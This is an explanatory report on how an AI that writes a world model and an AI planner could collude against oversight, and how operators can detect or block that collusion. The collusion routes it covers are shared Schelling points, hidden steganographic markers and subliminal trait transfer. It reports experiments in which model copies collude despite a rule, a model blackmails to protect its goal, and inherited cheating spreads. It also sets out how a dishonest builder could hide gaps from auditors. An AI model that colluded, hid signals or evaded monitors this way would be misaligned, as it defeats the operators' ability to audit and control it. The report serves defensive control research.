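A copy that needs an answer can find it by choosing the same title as any one of the copies that posted it. If each of *h* copies independently has probability *π* of having posted the answer under the chosen title, the search succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *π*)*ʰ*. When *π* is 10 percent, the chance of success is 10 percent with one such copy and 57 percent with eight.

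Tan and colleagues extended this calculation to include wrong guesses. They used only measurements of pairs to predict the collusion rates of groups of 4 to 16 copies, and their predictions were typically within about 2 points of the actual rates.

The figures for pairs apply when there is one builder and one planner. Several builder copies that each write part of a world model would be more like a larger group, because the planner would need to find only one of their gaps. But each additional gap is also one more that the auditors could find.

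In groups of 32 or more, most models colluded more than expected from their behavior in pairs, partly because copies followed precedent. In groups of 64, Gemma's copies saw what others had written in the first round before they had an answer of their own to share. They posted that answer 38 percent of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68 percent of the time after a page with 32 to 63. To check that the page was the cause, Tan and colleagues showed pairs of copies real pages from 64-copy games, and posting rose from 20 to 63 percent.

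Gemma's copies seem to have followed a habit they saw on the page, rather than returning a favour for an answer they needed. In a further experiment, posting rose from 19 to 42 percent when the notes gave an answer the reader needed, but to 65 percent when the same notes were about a state the reader had no use for. Qwen3-8B's copies reacted differently to several of the same pages, so precedent does not affect every model in the same way.

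### The rule against sharing

Tan and colleagues ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule. Removing it raised collusion in eight models, by 7 to 55 percentage points, and made no clear difference in four. It lowered collusion in the other two, Gemma and gpt-oss-120B. Mentioning sharing in order to ban it may have prompted them to share, but the experiment does not establish this. With the rule in place, Gemma colluded in 73 percent of chances and Qwen3-8B in 62 percent. The Qwen3-8B figure comes from a rerun of the test that gave the 58 percent in the table.

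Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the rule was in place. Without it, they settled on one title, posted everything in their notes, and colluded in 55 percent of the cases where they could. Their obedience to the rule had hidden how well they could coordinate. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki and almost never colluded, with or without the rule.

More capable models did not collude more. Tan and colleagues ordered the 14 models by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and short reasoning. Without the rule, collusion showed no clear trend. With the rule, collusion fell as scores rose, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when the four Claude models were excluded. A model's favourite titles are largely an accident of its training, so there is little reason for them to become more uniform as the model improves. However, the largest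 groups contained only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and stronger models might respond more to precedent.

### Groups that mix two models

Tan and colleagues also put Qwen3-8B and Gemma in the same groups. Qwen3-8B's most common title was the state's name followed by "construction occupation share", which made up 51 percent of its choices and none of Gemma's. Gemma chose "Construction Employment Share" 76 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Qwen3-8B. By the matching formula, the probability of choosing the same title is 0.30 for two copies of Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for two copies of Gemma, and 0.054 for one copy of each.

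All 11 mixed groups colluded less than the weighted average of the two models playing alone. With two copies of each model, for example, the rate was 29.5 percent, compared with an average of 44.5 percent. Copies mostly found answers on pages by copies of the same model. In a group with four copies of each, Qwen3-8B's copies colluded in 40 percent of chances and Gemma's in 50 percent, close to the 37 and 52 percent for groups of four copies of a single model.

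Every copy in these mixed groups still had at least one other copy of its own model to coordinate with. A builder and a planner made from different models would have no such partner, so the match of 5.4 percent is more informative about them than the modest drop in collusion in the mixed groups.

On average, copies always match at least as well as a mixed pair does. The average of the two models' own match rates exceeds the rate between them by

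½ Σ (*p*(*t*) − *q*(*t*))²

which cannot be negative. But this is true only of the average. Qwen3-32B matched Gemma 45 percent of the time and its own copies only 36 percent, although these estimates rest on just 189 titles from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which come from the same developer and the same series, matched only 2.7 percent of the time. A model's name is therefore a poor guide to what it will find salient, and an operator would do better to measure it.

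### From a page title to a gap in a world model

In most ways, a page title is easier to agree on than an omission. The question itself suggests a title, and Qwen3-8B's most common choice repeats the question's wording. The players' prompts are also almost identical and tell them about a shared place that they can write to and read from. A builder and a planner share the world model, but their instructions need not suggest that it has a second use. The builder must also find an omission that passes the acceptance test, and it may have thousands to choose from. Tan and colleagues note that other researchers found weaker agreement between models on harder targets, such as one exact scheme for hiding messages.

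The planner's task is easier in some respects. A copy in the quiz needed a wiki page's exact title, including capitalization, and could read only one page per round. A planner can examine many parts of the world model, and if it suspects something is wrong with fast charging, it might check similar cases and find that the model leaves out the heat from rapid alternation.

A limited search found no experiment that pairs a world-model builder with a planner, and so no direct measurement of how often copies would settle on the same gap in the world model. It did find studies of whether a model that writes code and a copy that checks it can agree on a signal.

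In a direct test, copies of one model could write world models for a later planner, with room for only some of the known hazards. Planners made from the same model, planners made from a different model, and an ordinary search algorithm would then each get the same limited number of attempts to find the missing hazards. The search algorithm's results would show how many are easy to find without coordination. The two kinds of planner would need to be equally good at finding hazards that engineers had left out. Otherwise, the copies might succeed more often only because their model knew more about the subject.

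## Hidden signals inside a world model

Copies that rely on a Schelling point have to guess which gap the other would choose. A builder could remove the guesswork by including a detail in the world model that looks meaningless to an auditor but that the planner can use to find the gap. This would be steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary.

A marker gives the builder more gaps to choose from. If the builder can't mark the gap, it has to leave out something that a copy of itself would think of, and the operator can look for the gap by asking fresh copies where they would leave one. A marker lets the builder pick an omission at random, or pick the one auditors are least likely to find, so the fresh copies' guesses don't help.

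The system that builds the world model and the planner still need a shared code, and they have no opportunity to agree on one. But a single code works for every gap in every world model, so they need to arrive at the same code only once. If the two are copies of the same model, they might also get a code from their shared training.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can write to each other only through a warden, who reads every letter and delivers only those that look innocent. The prisoners therefore have to hide the plan in innocent-looking letters. An operator is in a similar position to the warden, since it can read the whole world model but has to give the model to the planner.

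In authentication, a sender adds extra digits to a message to prove who wrote it. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* recalls his main result, that the sender can use some of those digits for a hidden message. This weakens the authentication but leaves the open message unchanged. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the scheme, so a warden who can read every word of a letter may still not know whether it contains a second message.

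Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes message *x*, and *S*(*x*) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. Cachin measures how different the two senders are by

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)]

If *D* is 0, a sender hiding messages writes any given message as often as an innocent sender does, so the warden can only guess. If the warden must never accuse an innocent sender, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2⁻ᴰ. When *D* is 0.1, that chance is at least 93 percent.

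*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) considers a warden with limited computing power that can study as many ordinary messages as it likes, then has to tell whether new ones are also ordinary. A scheme for hiding messages is secure if no practical method does noticeably better than guessing. The paper proves that two parties with a secret key can hide messages this securely whenever ordinary messages vary enough, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

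Both definitions compare a suspicious message with ordinary ones, which is a problem for text written by AI systems. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting innocent examples is circular, because one must first know which texts hide something. They also note that normal writing differs between models and training methods, so examples from one model may not suit another. World models written by engineers might be innocent, but even an innocent AI-written one would probably look different. The operator cannot rely on the builder for harmless examples either, because a dishonest builder could put the same kinds of marks in all of them.

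### How little a signal has to carry

Picking out one of 50 omissions takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so six yes-or-no choices are enough. Twenty bits can specify even the gap that opens after only one of about a million ten-action sequences.

A large world model contains thousands of choices that hardly affect its predictions, such as the names of variables, the order of equations and the rounding of constants. If 2,000 of these are free choices between two options, they could in principle carry 2,000 bits. An operator who removed 99 percent of those bits would leave 20, still enough to pick out one action sequence from a million.

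The signal doesn't have to be complete, because three bits would narrow 50 omissions down to six or seven, which a planner could check one by one. A builder with room for more bits could also repeat the signal so that it survived if the operator changed part of the file. Hopper and colleagues mention that the timing of emails can carry a message too, so an operator should pass on world models at times the builder doesn't control.

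### What current models can hide and read

Even where there is room for a hidden signal, a model may not be able to use it. According to Anwar and colleagues, Zolkowski and colleagues found in 2025 experiments that language models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse on more complex texts. In another 2025 study, Skaf and colleagues trained a small model with a filter that penalised certain words and symbols, and the model learned to use substitutes that the filter did not catch.

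In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to answer ordinary requests while hiding a short message according to a given rule. A second run of the same model, given the same rule, then tried to read the message. In 168 of 7,200 answers, the message was recoverable but the second run missed it. Failing to recover a message from an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer doesn't contain one.

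Tailor and colleagues could reconstruct the message in 706 answers from patterns that the rule had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, 28 percent of its answers. The researchers discovered some of the patterns by looking through the answers, which could have led them to see messages in noise, but they found nothing when they applied the same methods to 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

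Under one rule, Gemini recovered the message from 331 of its own 400 answers, although the original check found it in none of them. The rule specified how to turn the message into symbols but not how to fit the symbols into the text. Gemini's two runs seem to have handled that step compatibly without communicating. A builder and a planner would need similar compatibility, but they would have to reach it without a rule or an instruction to hide anything.

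Models differed greatly in their ability to read the messages. Given the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini read 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini read 19 and Claude read one. Much of Claude's difficulty came from lacking a method for extracting the symbols. On a set of 72 texts, instructions for extracting them raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30.

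Tailor and colleagues also edited 58 texts to change one character of the hidden message. Gemini gave the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in four. It may have been completing a likely word from partial evidence. If so, slightly damaging a signal would not reliably stop a planner from reading it.

Detecting hidden signals from a model's internal activity is promising but not yet dependable. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found that it worked on five open models, failed after training designed to evade it, and worked again when they restricted the models' choice of wording. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) adds that statistical oddities in a text are only indirect evidence of a hidden message, while recovering the message is direct. For a world model, direct evidence might be a rule that uses the layout of each new file to predict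 where its gap lies.

### Measuring who benefits from a text

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what readers do after seeing a text, instead of at whether the text looks odd. A hidden message is useful only if it helps the intended receiver do something, and it should help that receiver more than it helps an outsider. They call the difference the steganographic gap, which has nothing to do with a gap in a world model. The auditor chooses a task and measures how much the text improves each reader's score:

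steganographic gap = receiver's gain − outsider's gain

The outsider should be about as capable as the receiver but not know the code. Dividing the gap between their gains by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is 0 if the outsider benefits just as much and 1 if only the receiver benefits. The measure requires no examples of innocent text. In principle, it works even when the text is statistically identical to innocent text, where inspecting the text alone could not help.

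In one experiment, models had to track which side of a coin faced up after a series of flips. Anwar and colleagues trained one version to write out its reasoning with one code word for each side, another to choose between two code words for each side, and a third to use no code words.

The version with two words per side gained 52 percentage points in accuracy from its own notes. The version without a code gained only about 4 points from those notes, so the normalised gap was 0.92. The version with one word per side, which knew half the code, gained 37 points from the same notes, for a normalised gap of 0.29. When that version was the receiver and the one without a code was the outsider, the normalised gap was 0.70. The outsiders in the last two comparisons each lacked two code words, but the gaps were very different. An auditor therefore has to measure how well an outsider reads a text rather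 than infer it from how much of the code the outsider lacks.

The size of the gap also depends on the outsider. Outsiders given more time to reason worked out the code more often, which reduced the gap. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, and outsiders based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5. They suggest that related models may partly decode one another's codes, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards interfered. If the first explanation is right, using an outsider related to the builder would make a hidden signal look weaker than it is.

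The measure also misses signals that everyone can read. When a model learned to hint at a loan decision through the tone of a summary, an untrained model understood the tone just as well, so the measured gap was not positive. The measure could likewise be zero if a builder marked a gap in the world model in a way that any capable planner would understand.

### Swapping the planner

An operator could apply this idea to world models, although Anwar and colleagues did not test that application. The operator would give the same world model to two planners, one related to the AI that built it and one unrelated, and compare how often each planner's plans cause real violations of the safety specification.

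Some violations would happen without any signal, because an ordinary search can find gaps. To allow for this, the operator also prepares a plain version of the battery model, with the same equations but standard names, order and layout. The missing heat is missing from both versions. Each planner works with each version many times, and the operator tries the plans on spare batteries. Suppose the cells overheat this often:

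| Planner | Plain version | Builder's version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the builder | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| Unrelated | 12% | 17% | 5 points |

The steganographic gap is 25 − 5 = 20 points, and the normalised gap is 20/25 = 0.8. The unrelated planner gained a fifth as much from the builder's version as the related planner did. With 200 independent runs for each of the four percentages, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would be about 10 to 30 points.

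The cause might also be something other than a signal. The related planner might be better at noticing such details, as Gemini was in Tailor and colleagues' comparison, or it might find the builder's style easier to work with. The unrelated planner might also have noticed the missing heat and avoided using it.

The operator can test some of these explanations by repeating the experiment with a builder from the second planner's family. If each planner benefits more from its own family's world models, a general difference in skill can't be the whole explanation. The operator can also delete a hazard at random after the builder has finished. The builder can't have marked that gap, so if the related planner is still better at finding it in the builder's version, something other than a signal must be helping.

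A result near zero would not prove that the model contains no hidden signals. Anwar and colleagues warn that a receiver might do badly on purpose, or use the hidden information only after the test. The auditor might also have picked the wrong task, for example by counting overheated cells when the marker points to a way of destabilising the grid. Their suggestions include testing for several kinds of harm and keeping the outsider's identity secret, which makes it harder for a receiver to hide its advantage by imitating the outsider's score. An advantage of the measure is that it depends on how useful a signal is rather than how long it is, so a single bit can produce a large gap if it settles what the planner should do.

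### Rewriting the world model

The operator can try to destroy a hidden signal instead of looking for it. Postal censors in the twentieth century sometimes rephrased telegrams to do this. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording had carried a hidden message.

The operator could run the world model through a program that renames every variable by a fixed rule, sorts the equations, deletes the comments and converts everything to the same units. Two models that differ only in these ways then become the same file, so none of these choices can carry a message. The program can turn all models that behave alike into the same file only if the builder has to write in a restricted language, because no algorithm can decide for all programs whether two of them always behave alike.

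Rewriting by a language model is less reliable. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to hide an applicant's nationality in a loan summary in six different ways. Two used formatting, two used wording, and two used the meaning of the text, for example by presenting the same facts favourably or unfavourably. A receiver who could read the signal made the right decision on the loan every time, while a reader who judged only by the applicant's finances would be right about 70 percent of the time. A receiver trained to rely on the signal can do worse than that once rewriting disrupts it. They then had a language model rewrite the summaries, either lightly or with instructions to disrupt every possible hidden signal:

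| Where the signal was | Receiver correct after light rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

Even aggressive rewriting barely affected the signals hidden in the meaning, and it damaged the content of 16 percent of the summaries. One rewrite relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the number. In a world model, a mistake like that could create a new gap. A language model should therefore not rewrite equations unless a program checks that the old and new versions make the same predictions.

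A builder could also hide a signal in a world model's content, for example by choosing which minor effects to include or which hazards to treat in most detail. Converting the model to a standard form cannot remove these choices without changing that content.

### An independent restatement

The operator could go further and have an engineer or an unrelated AI system rewrite the world model from scratch, using the builder's version as a guide. The planner would see only the new version. This removes more of the builder's choices, because someone else decides how to organise the model and which details to include. It would not help much if the second writer were a copy of the builder, which might reproduce the signal, deliberately or not.

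The second writer should also have the original data sheets and measurements, because someone who only translates the builder's equations will leave out the same heat. Reading the sources gives the writer a chance of noticing that it is missing.

A restatement can also reveal a signal instead of destroying it. In the coin experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coded notes to benefit the outsider as much as possible while keeping the receiver's answers the same. This nearly eliminated the steganographic gap, because the outsider could now understand the notes. If the same method worked on a world model, it might show the operator where to look for the gap. But the training needed a receiver that already used the code and a task with known answers, and an operator who only suspects collusion may have neither.

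The operator can check a restatement by swapping the planners again. In the loan experiment, this kind of check correctly showed that the two signals in the meaning had survived aggressive rewriting. The steganographic gap went from 28 to 30 points for one signal and from 48 to 42 points for the other.

### Constants that follow a public rule

Numbers need separate treatment because a standard form can limit how many digits they have but can't ensure that the digits are right. Suppose the battery model has 40 constants, and the measurements are too imprecise to settle the last digit of each. Each of these digits has ten possible values, so it could carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, and all 40 could carry about 133 bits.

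To prevent this, the operator can publish a rule before the builder starts work, specifying which data to use for each constant, how to calculate it and how to round the result. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, or the operator can fill in the numbers itself.

The history of US cryptographic standards shows why the rule has to cover every input. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to create digital signatures. Part of each curve came from putting a starting number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed but unpredictable way. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. An agency that secretly knew how to attack certain curves could have tried different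 seeds until one produced such a curve.

The suspicion had some basis. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, notes that the NSA put a backdoor in a different system, the random-number generator Dual_EC. The origin of the curve seeds remained unknown until October 2026, when a team at Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to trace them to an ordinary random-number generator that started from the current time.

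Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and calculated how much choice the NSA could have had. Even if it could have used any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits. The attack that some cryptographers had worried about would have used 70 bits. It is still unexplained why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

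The standard had described the curves as generated "verifiably at random", as Valsorda noted when announcing a bounty for the seeds. People could verify that each curve came from its seed, but they couldn't rule out that someone had picked the seed for a purpose. A rule for a world model likewise has to specify where the data come from, because a builder that can choose between two equally good data sets for each of 40 constants can still encode 40 bits in those choices.

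How much freedom is safe also depends on what someone could do with it. Thirty bits were too few to aim for a rare weak curve, but a builder needs only six to point to one of 50 omissions.

Designers have closed hidden channels in narrower settings. The cryptographer Yvo Desmedt proposed an authentication system that provably has no room for hidden messages. One use is treaty verification, where a country might receive messages from observation posts on another's territory. The contents of an authentication code can follow fixed rules, but the builder of a world model has to decide what belongs in it, and nobody can fully specify that in advance without doing the builder's job.

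Unlike a standard form, a rule for constants can also close some gaps. If the rule requires the warehouse robot's braking force to come from tests with a full load, the builder can't use the figure for an empty robot. But a rule that requires using last year's battery logs won't reveal the heat from rapid alternation, because those logs contain hardly any rapid alternation.

### What rewriting leaves in place

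A rewrite that preserves the meaning of a world model also preserves its errors. In standard form, the battery model still leaves out the heat from rapid alternation, and an ordinary planner can exploit the omission. Removing signals helps only with gaps the planner would not have found without them.

If the builder relied on a marker for one of those gaps and didn't expect the rewriting that removes it, the planner can only guess where the gap is. A builder that expects the rewriting would do better to choose a Schelling point, but the operator may be able to find that point by questioning fresh copies.

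## Using different model families for the builder and the planner

Schelling points and unspoken codes both work best between copies of the same model. An operator can make them harder to use by choosing a builder and a planner from different model families. *Inherited Weights* (2026) defines a family as a set of models that share a pretrained ancestor, so two models with different names still belong to the same family if they come from the same base model.

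Using different model families for the builder and the planner might remove three things that copies of one model share: a sense of which option stands out, an ability to read each other's signals, and goals. The evidence that this helps is strongest for the sense of which option stands out and weakest for goals.

### What a second family changes

Different models seldom chose the same page title in Tan and colleagues' quiz. But different models matched about half the time in Ballestero and colleagues' games, where some answers stand out to almost everyone. Coordinating on a gap in a world model could resemble either task. If one omission is the obvious choice to anyone who knows batteries, two unrelated models may well both think of it.

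Hidden codes also seem harder to use across families. In Tailor and colleagues' experiment, Claude could read almost none of the hidden messages that Gemini could read. But Claude failed partly because it lacked a method for reading them, which a more capable planner might work out. The planner-swap test would show whether a particular builder and planner have the same difficulty.

Model families differ in how readily they take harmful actions. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) used a test scenario from Anthropic in which an AI agent can blackmail someone to protect its goal. Google's Gemma 4 31B did so nearly every time, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super in about 5 percent of runs, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B in 2 percent. A builder inclined to break rules could not rely on a planner from another family to cooperate.

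This is weak evidence about goals, though. Models from both families could develop the goal of reducing human control, since that would help with many different aims. Using a second family also doesn't remove other motives for collusion, such as a shared reward.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the best-studied case of a model's output carrying something that mainly related models pick up. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student, which had started from the same base model as the teacher, began to name the owl as its favourite animal. The preference did not transfer when the base models differed, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

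Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that a teacher model can pass on more than preferences this way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. Another teacher cheated at a chess task, and its students cheated in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the same model without the training.

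In these cases teacher and student shared a base model. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass a skill, counting letters, from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student through answers to unrelated questions. The Nemotron student scored 9.5 percent, almost the same as a control student's 9.3, while Qwen students improved from 27 percent to as much as 60. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 81 percent.

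Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. Telling a model to love owls has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. A student trained on that model's output learns a similar vector. The vector means owls in a model with the same internal layout, but may mean nothing in another. To test this, they took vectors for ten traits from a Qwen model and from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model, and checked whether adding a vector helped a model predict what a teacher with that trait had written. It helped most reliably when the text and the vector came from the same model. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written.

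Later work found that traits can sometimes pass between different base models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose pretraining they could compare in detail. They trained students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from teachers without one. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

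| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny, but not always. One student with different starting weights and a different data order gained 61 points.

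Using different models did even less to prevent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and transfer was not consistently stronger within same-model pairs. However, those probabilities include the ones for the animal's name, so the signal is less hidden than in a list of numbers. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of this training, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

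Subliminal learning can happen without LoRA, a training method that restricts how a model's weights can change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed this, contradicting *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which attributed the effect to LoRA. With about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained without restrictions named the cat 3 percent of the time, and one trained with the tightest restriction did so 87 percent of the time. With 500,000 sequences, unrestricted training also transferred the preference strongly. A test on a small dataset may therefore miss a trait that would pass in full-scale training. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

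An inherited trait can be hard to see in a model's answers. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's standard opening instructions, and it named the wolf in about half of its answers. Without those instructions it did so in 13 percent, only slightly above its starting rate of 9 percent. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a trait down ten generations of one Qwen model, each trained on the output of the last. The share of answers that showed the trait fell from 100 percent to 56 after one step and to 21 by the tenth. When they removed the standard instructions, the tenth generation never showed the trait, but they could still detect it in the model's internal activity.

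All of this works by training, which changes the student's weights. A planner that only reads or searches a world model keeps the same weights. Subliminal learning shows that a model's output can contain traces that related models absorb more easily, but not that a planner could pick up such traces by reading. The risk is more direct if the operator trains the planner on text that the builder wrote. Training it on simulated battery data is probably safer, because the program's equations produce those numbers and the builder does not choose each one.

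### Families that have learned from each other

Ordinary training on another model's answers can transfer habits between model families. Gemma 3 27B tends to become despondent when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Conmy collected its answers to 20,000 everyday prompts, removed those with any detectable negative emotion, and trained a Qwen base model on the rest. The trained model was more despondent than the same base model trained on answers from Meta's Llama. In another experiment, a Llama model trained on Qwen's answers denied about 35 percent of a set of documented facts that are politically sensitive in China, up from 1 percent before. Conmy had removed the only four answers on such topics that a filter found among the 20,000.

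Blackmail spread less evenly across models. Training on Gemma 4's answers raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 percent, but the small Qwen base model did not learn to blackmail. Deleting the role-play prompts from Nemotron's training data made no difference. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with a Qwen model's answers cut the rate to 9 percent.

Nobody has fully explained these results. Feng and colleagues report that later work on a similar cross-family transfer traced the effect to faint clues in the wording, which people and other models can often spot. If that also happened here, the clues are not a private code, and using a different family would not stop a model from learning from them.

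Developers often train models on the outputs of other companies' models. DeepSeek, for example, made several models by training Qwen base models on answers from R1. These models are built on Qwen but respond like R1 in some ways. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve models that other teams had built from these DeepSeek models and found R1's signature in the responses of all twelve. It also notes that another model, Dream-7B, was trained partly on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude. An operator who uses two such models as builder and planner has less separation between them than their names suggest.

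Even models with no common teacher can have similar internals. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a similar internal arrangement in small models from several families and predicted that it came from shared lineage. If so, two models trained from scratch without a teacher should have fitted the pattern poorly, but they ranked fifth and seventh of fourteen for fit. Both ranked ahead of the two Llama models in the comparison, which Meta had made with help from a larger teacher. Models may converge because they all learn from similar text about the same world.

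Even if the operator finds two families with nothing in common, using one for the builder and the other for the planner only removes coordination between them. The planner can still exploit any gap in the world model that its search can reach, whichever family built the model.

### Comparing world models from several families

A second family may be more useful for finding the omission. The operator can ask builders from several families to model the same batteries separately, then run a program that looks for situations where the models' predictions differ. If one model predicts extra heat from rapid alternation and the others don't, an engineer can test a spare battery to see which prediction is right. The operator could also require a plan to be safe in every model.

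Software engineers have tried a similar approach, called N-version programming, since the 1970s. Several teams each write the same program, and a disagreement between the versions reveals a fault. If two versions each fail on 1 percent of inputs, and their failures are independent, they fail together on 0.01 percent.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 why that figure is too optimistic. Some inputs are harder than others, so teams that never speak to each other still tend to fail on the same ones. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a version fails on input *x*. Two versions written separately both fail there with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

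probability that both fail = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Suppose each version fails half the time on the same difficult 2 percent of inputs and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 percent of all inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01 percent. But both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 0.5 percent of all inputs, or fifty times as many.

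Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that different inputs are hard for each. If *θ_A* and *θ_B* are the two difficulty functions, then

probability that both fail = (mean of *θ_A*) × (mean of *θ_B*) + covariance of *θ_A* and *θ_B*

If methods A and B each have trouble with 2 percent of inputs and those inputs don't overlap, the two versions never fail together. If half of the difficult inputs are the same for both, they fail together on 0.25 percent of all inputs. The covariance can therefore be negative, which means two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For world models, one builder might start from the physics of the cells and another from measurements of whole battery packs. Giving two model families the same documents and instructions reduces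 the benefit of using different families.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment they published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a version only if it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and the rest were each right on more than 99 percent of the tests. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent, and as many as eight failed together on some tests.

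These averages apply to honest builders and random inputs. A dishonest builder can leave out a hazard that it expects other families to leave out too. Suppose a second family's model covers 80 of 100 relevant hazards. If the builder omits one of the 100 at random, comparing the two models has an 80 percent chance of revealing the omission, but the comparison can't reveal it if the second model omits the same hazard. The builder would have to predict what the other family's model omits, which is difficult, though easier for hazards that hardly anyone writes about.

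### Errors that language models share

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were regular enough to sort the models into groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more between more accurate models. An operator who picks the two best models available may therefore get less varied errors than with a weaker pair.

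In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) had three language models, two from Alibaba and one from OpenAI, write world models in the form of programs that predict how simulated objects move. In one task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door in a wall. As a check, Bai and Xiong placed the agent beside the wall, well away from the door, and pushed it into the wall for five steps. The simulator blocked every push.

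None of the 48 candidate programs represented the wall. In 43, the agent went straight through it. In one, the agent stayed still, and in four it moved towards the goal regardless of the push. Two programs supposedly included obstacles, but they put the barrier at the door, the only place the agent could cross.

Only 21 of the 892 recorded movements touched the wall, so the recordings contained little information about it. The programs that Bai and Xiong selected for planning still reached the goal in about 94 percent of trials, and failing to model the wall correctly barely hurt the score. If the safety specification had forbidden hitting the wall, a planner could have proved a plan safe in any of the 43 programs that let the agent pass through it, because nothing in those programs counts as a hit. Comparing the model families would not have helped either. All three models had the same recordings,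 so the experiment does not show whether they shared a blind spot or just lacked data. Bai and Xiong later had the models write a general routine for walls. It passed its own tests, but the recordings contained too few contacts to fit it properly, and the agent still went through the wall.

Another of their tasks shows that a developer's name is a poor guide to how much models differ. A robot arm has two joints, and a good world model has to calculate the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 found this rule in every run, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never did. An operator who compared models from two companies could have picked Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, which both missed the rule, while comparing the two Alibaba models would have exposed the omission.

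The models that left the rule out could state it. Bai and Xiong had each model list 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before it saw any task, and both lists included the missing rule. When each model had its own list in the prompt, the planner's success rate rose from 16 to 84 percent with Qwen3-Coder and from 49 to 86 percent with gpt-oss-120b. Asking builders to list possible mechanisms before they see the data takes little work and may reduce honest omissions as much as adding another model family. A dishonest builder could leave the same rule off its list, but it would have to do so before the data could show it which omission would go undetected.

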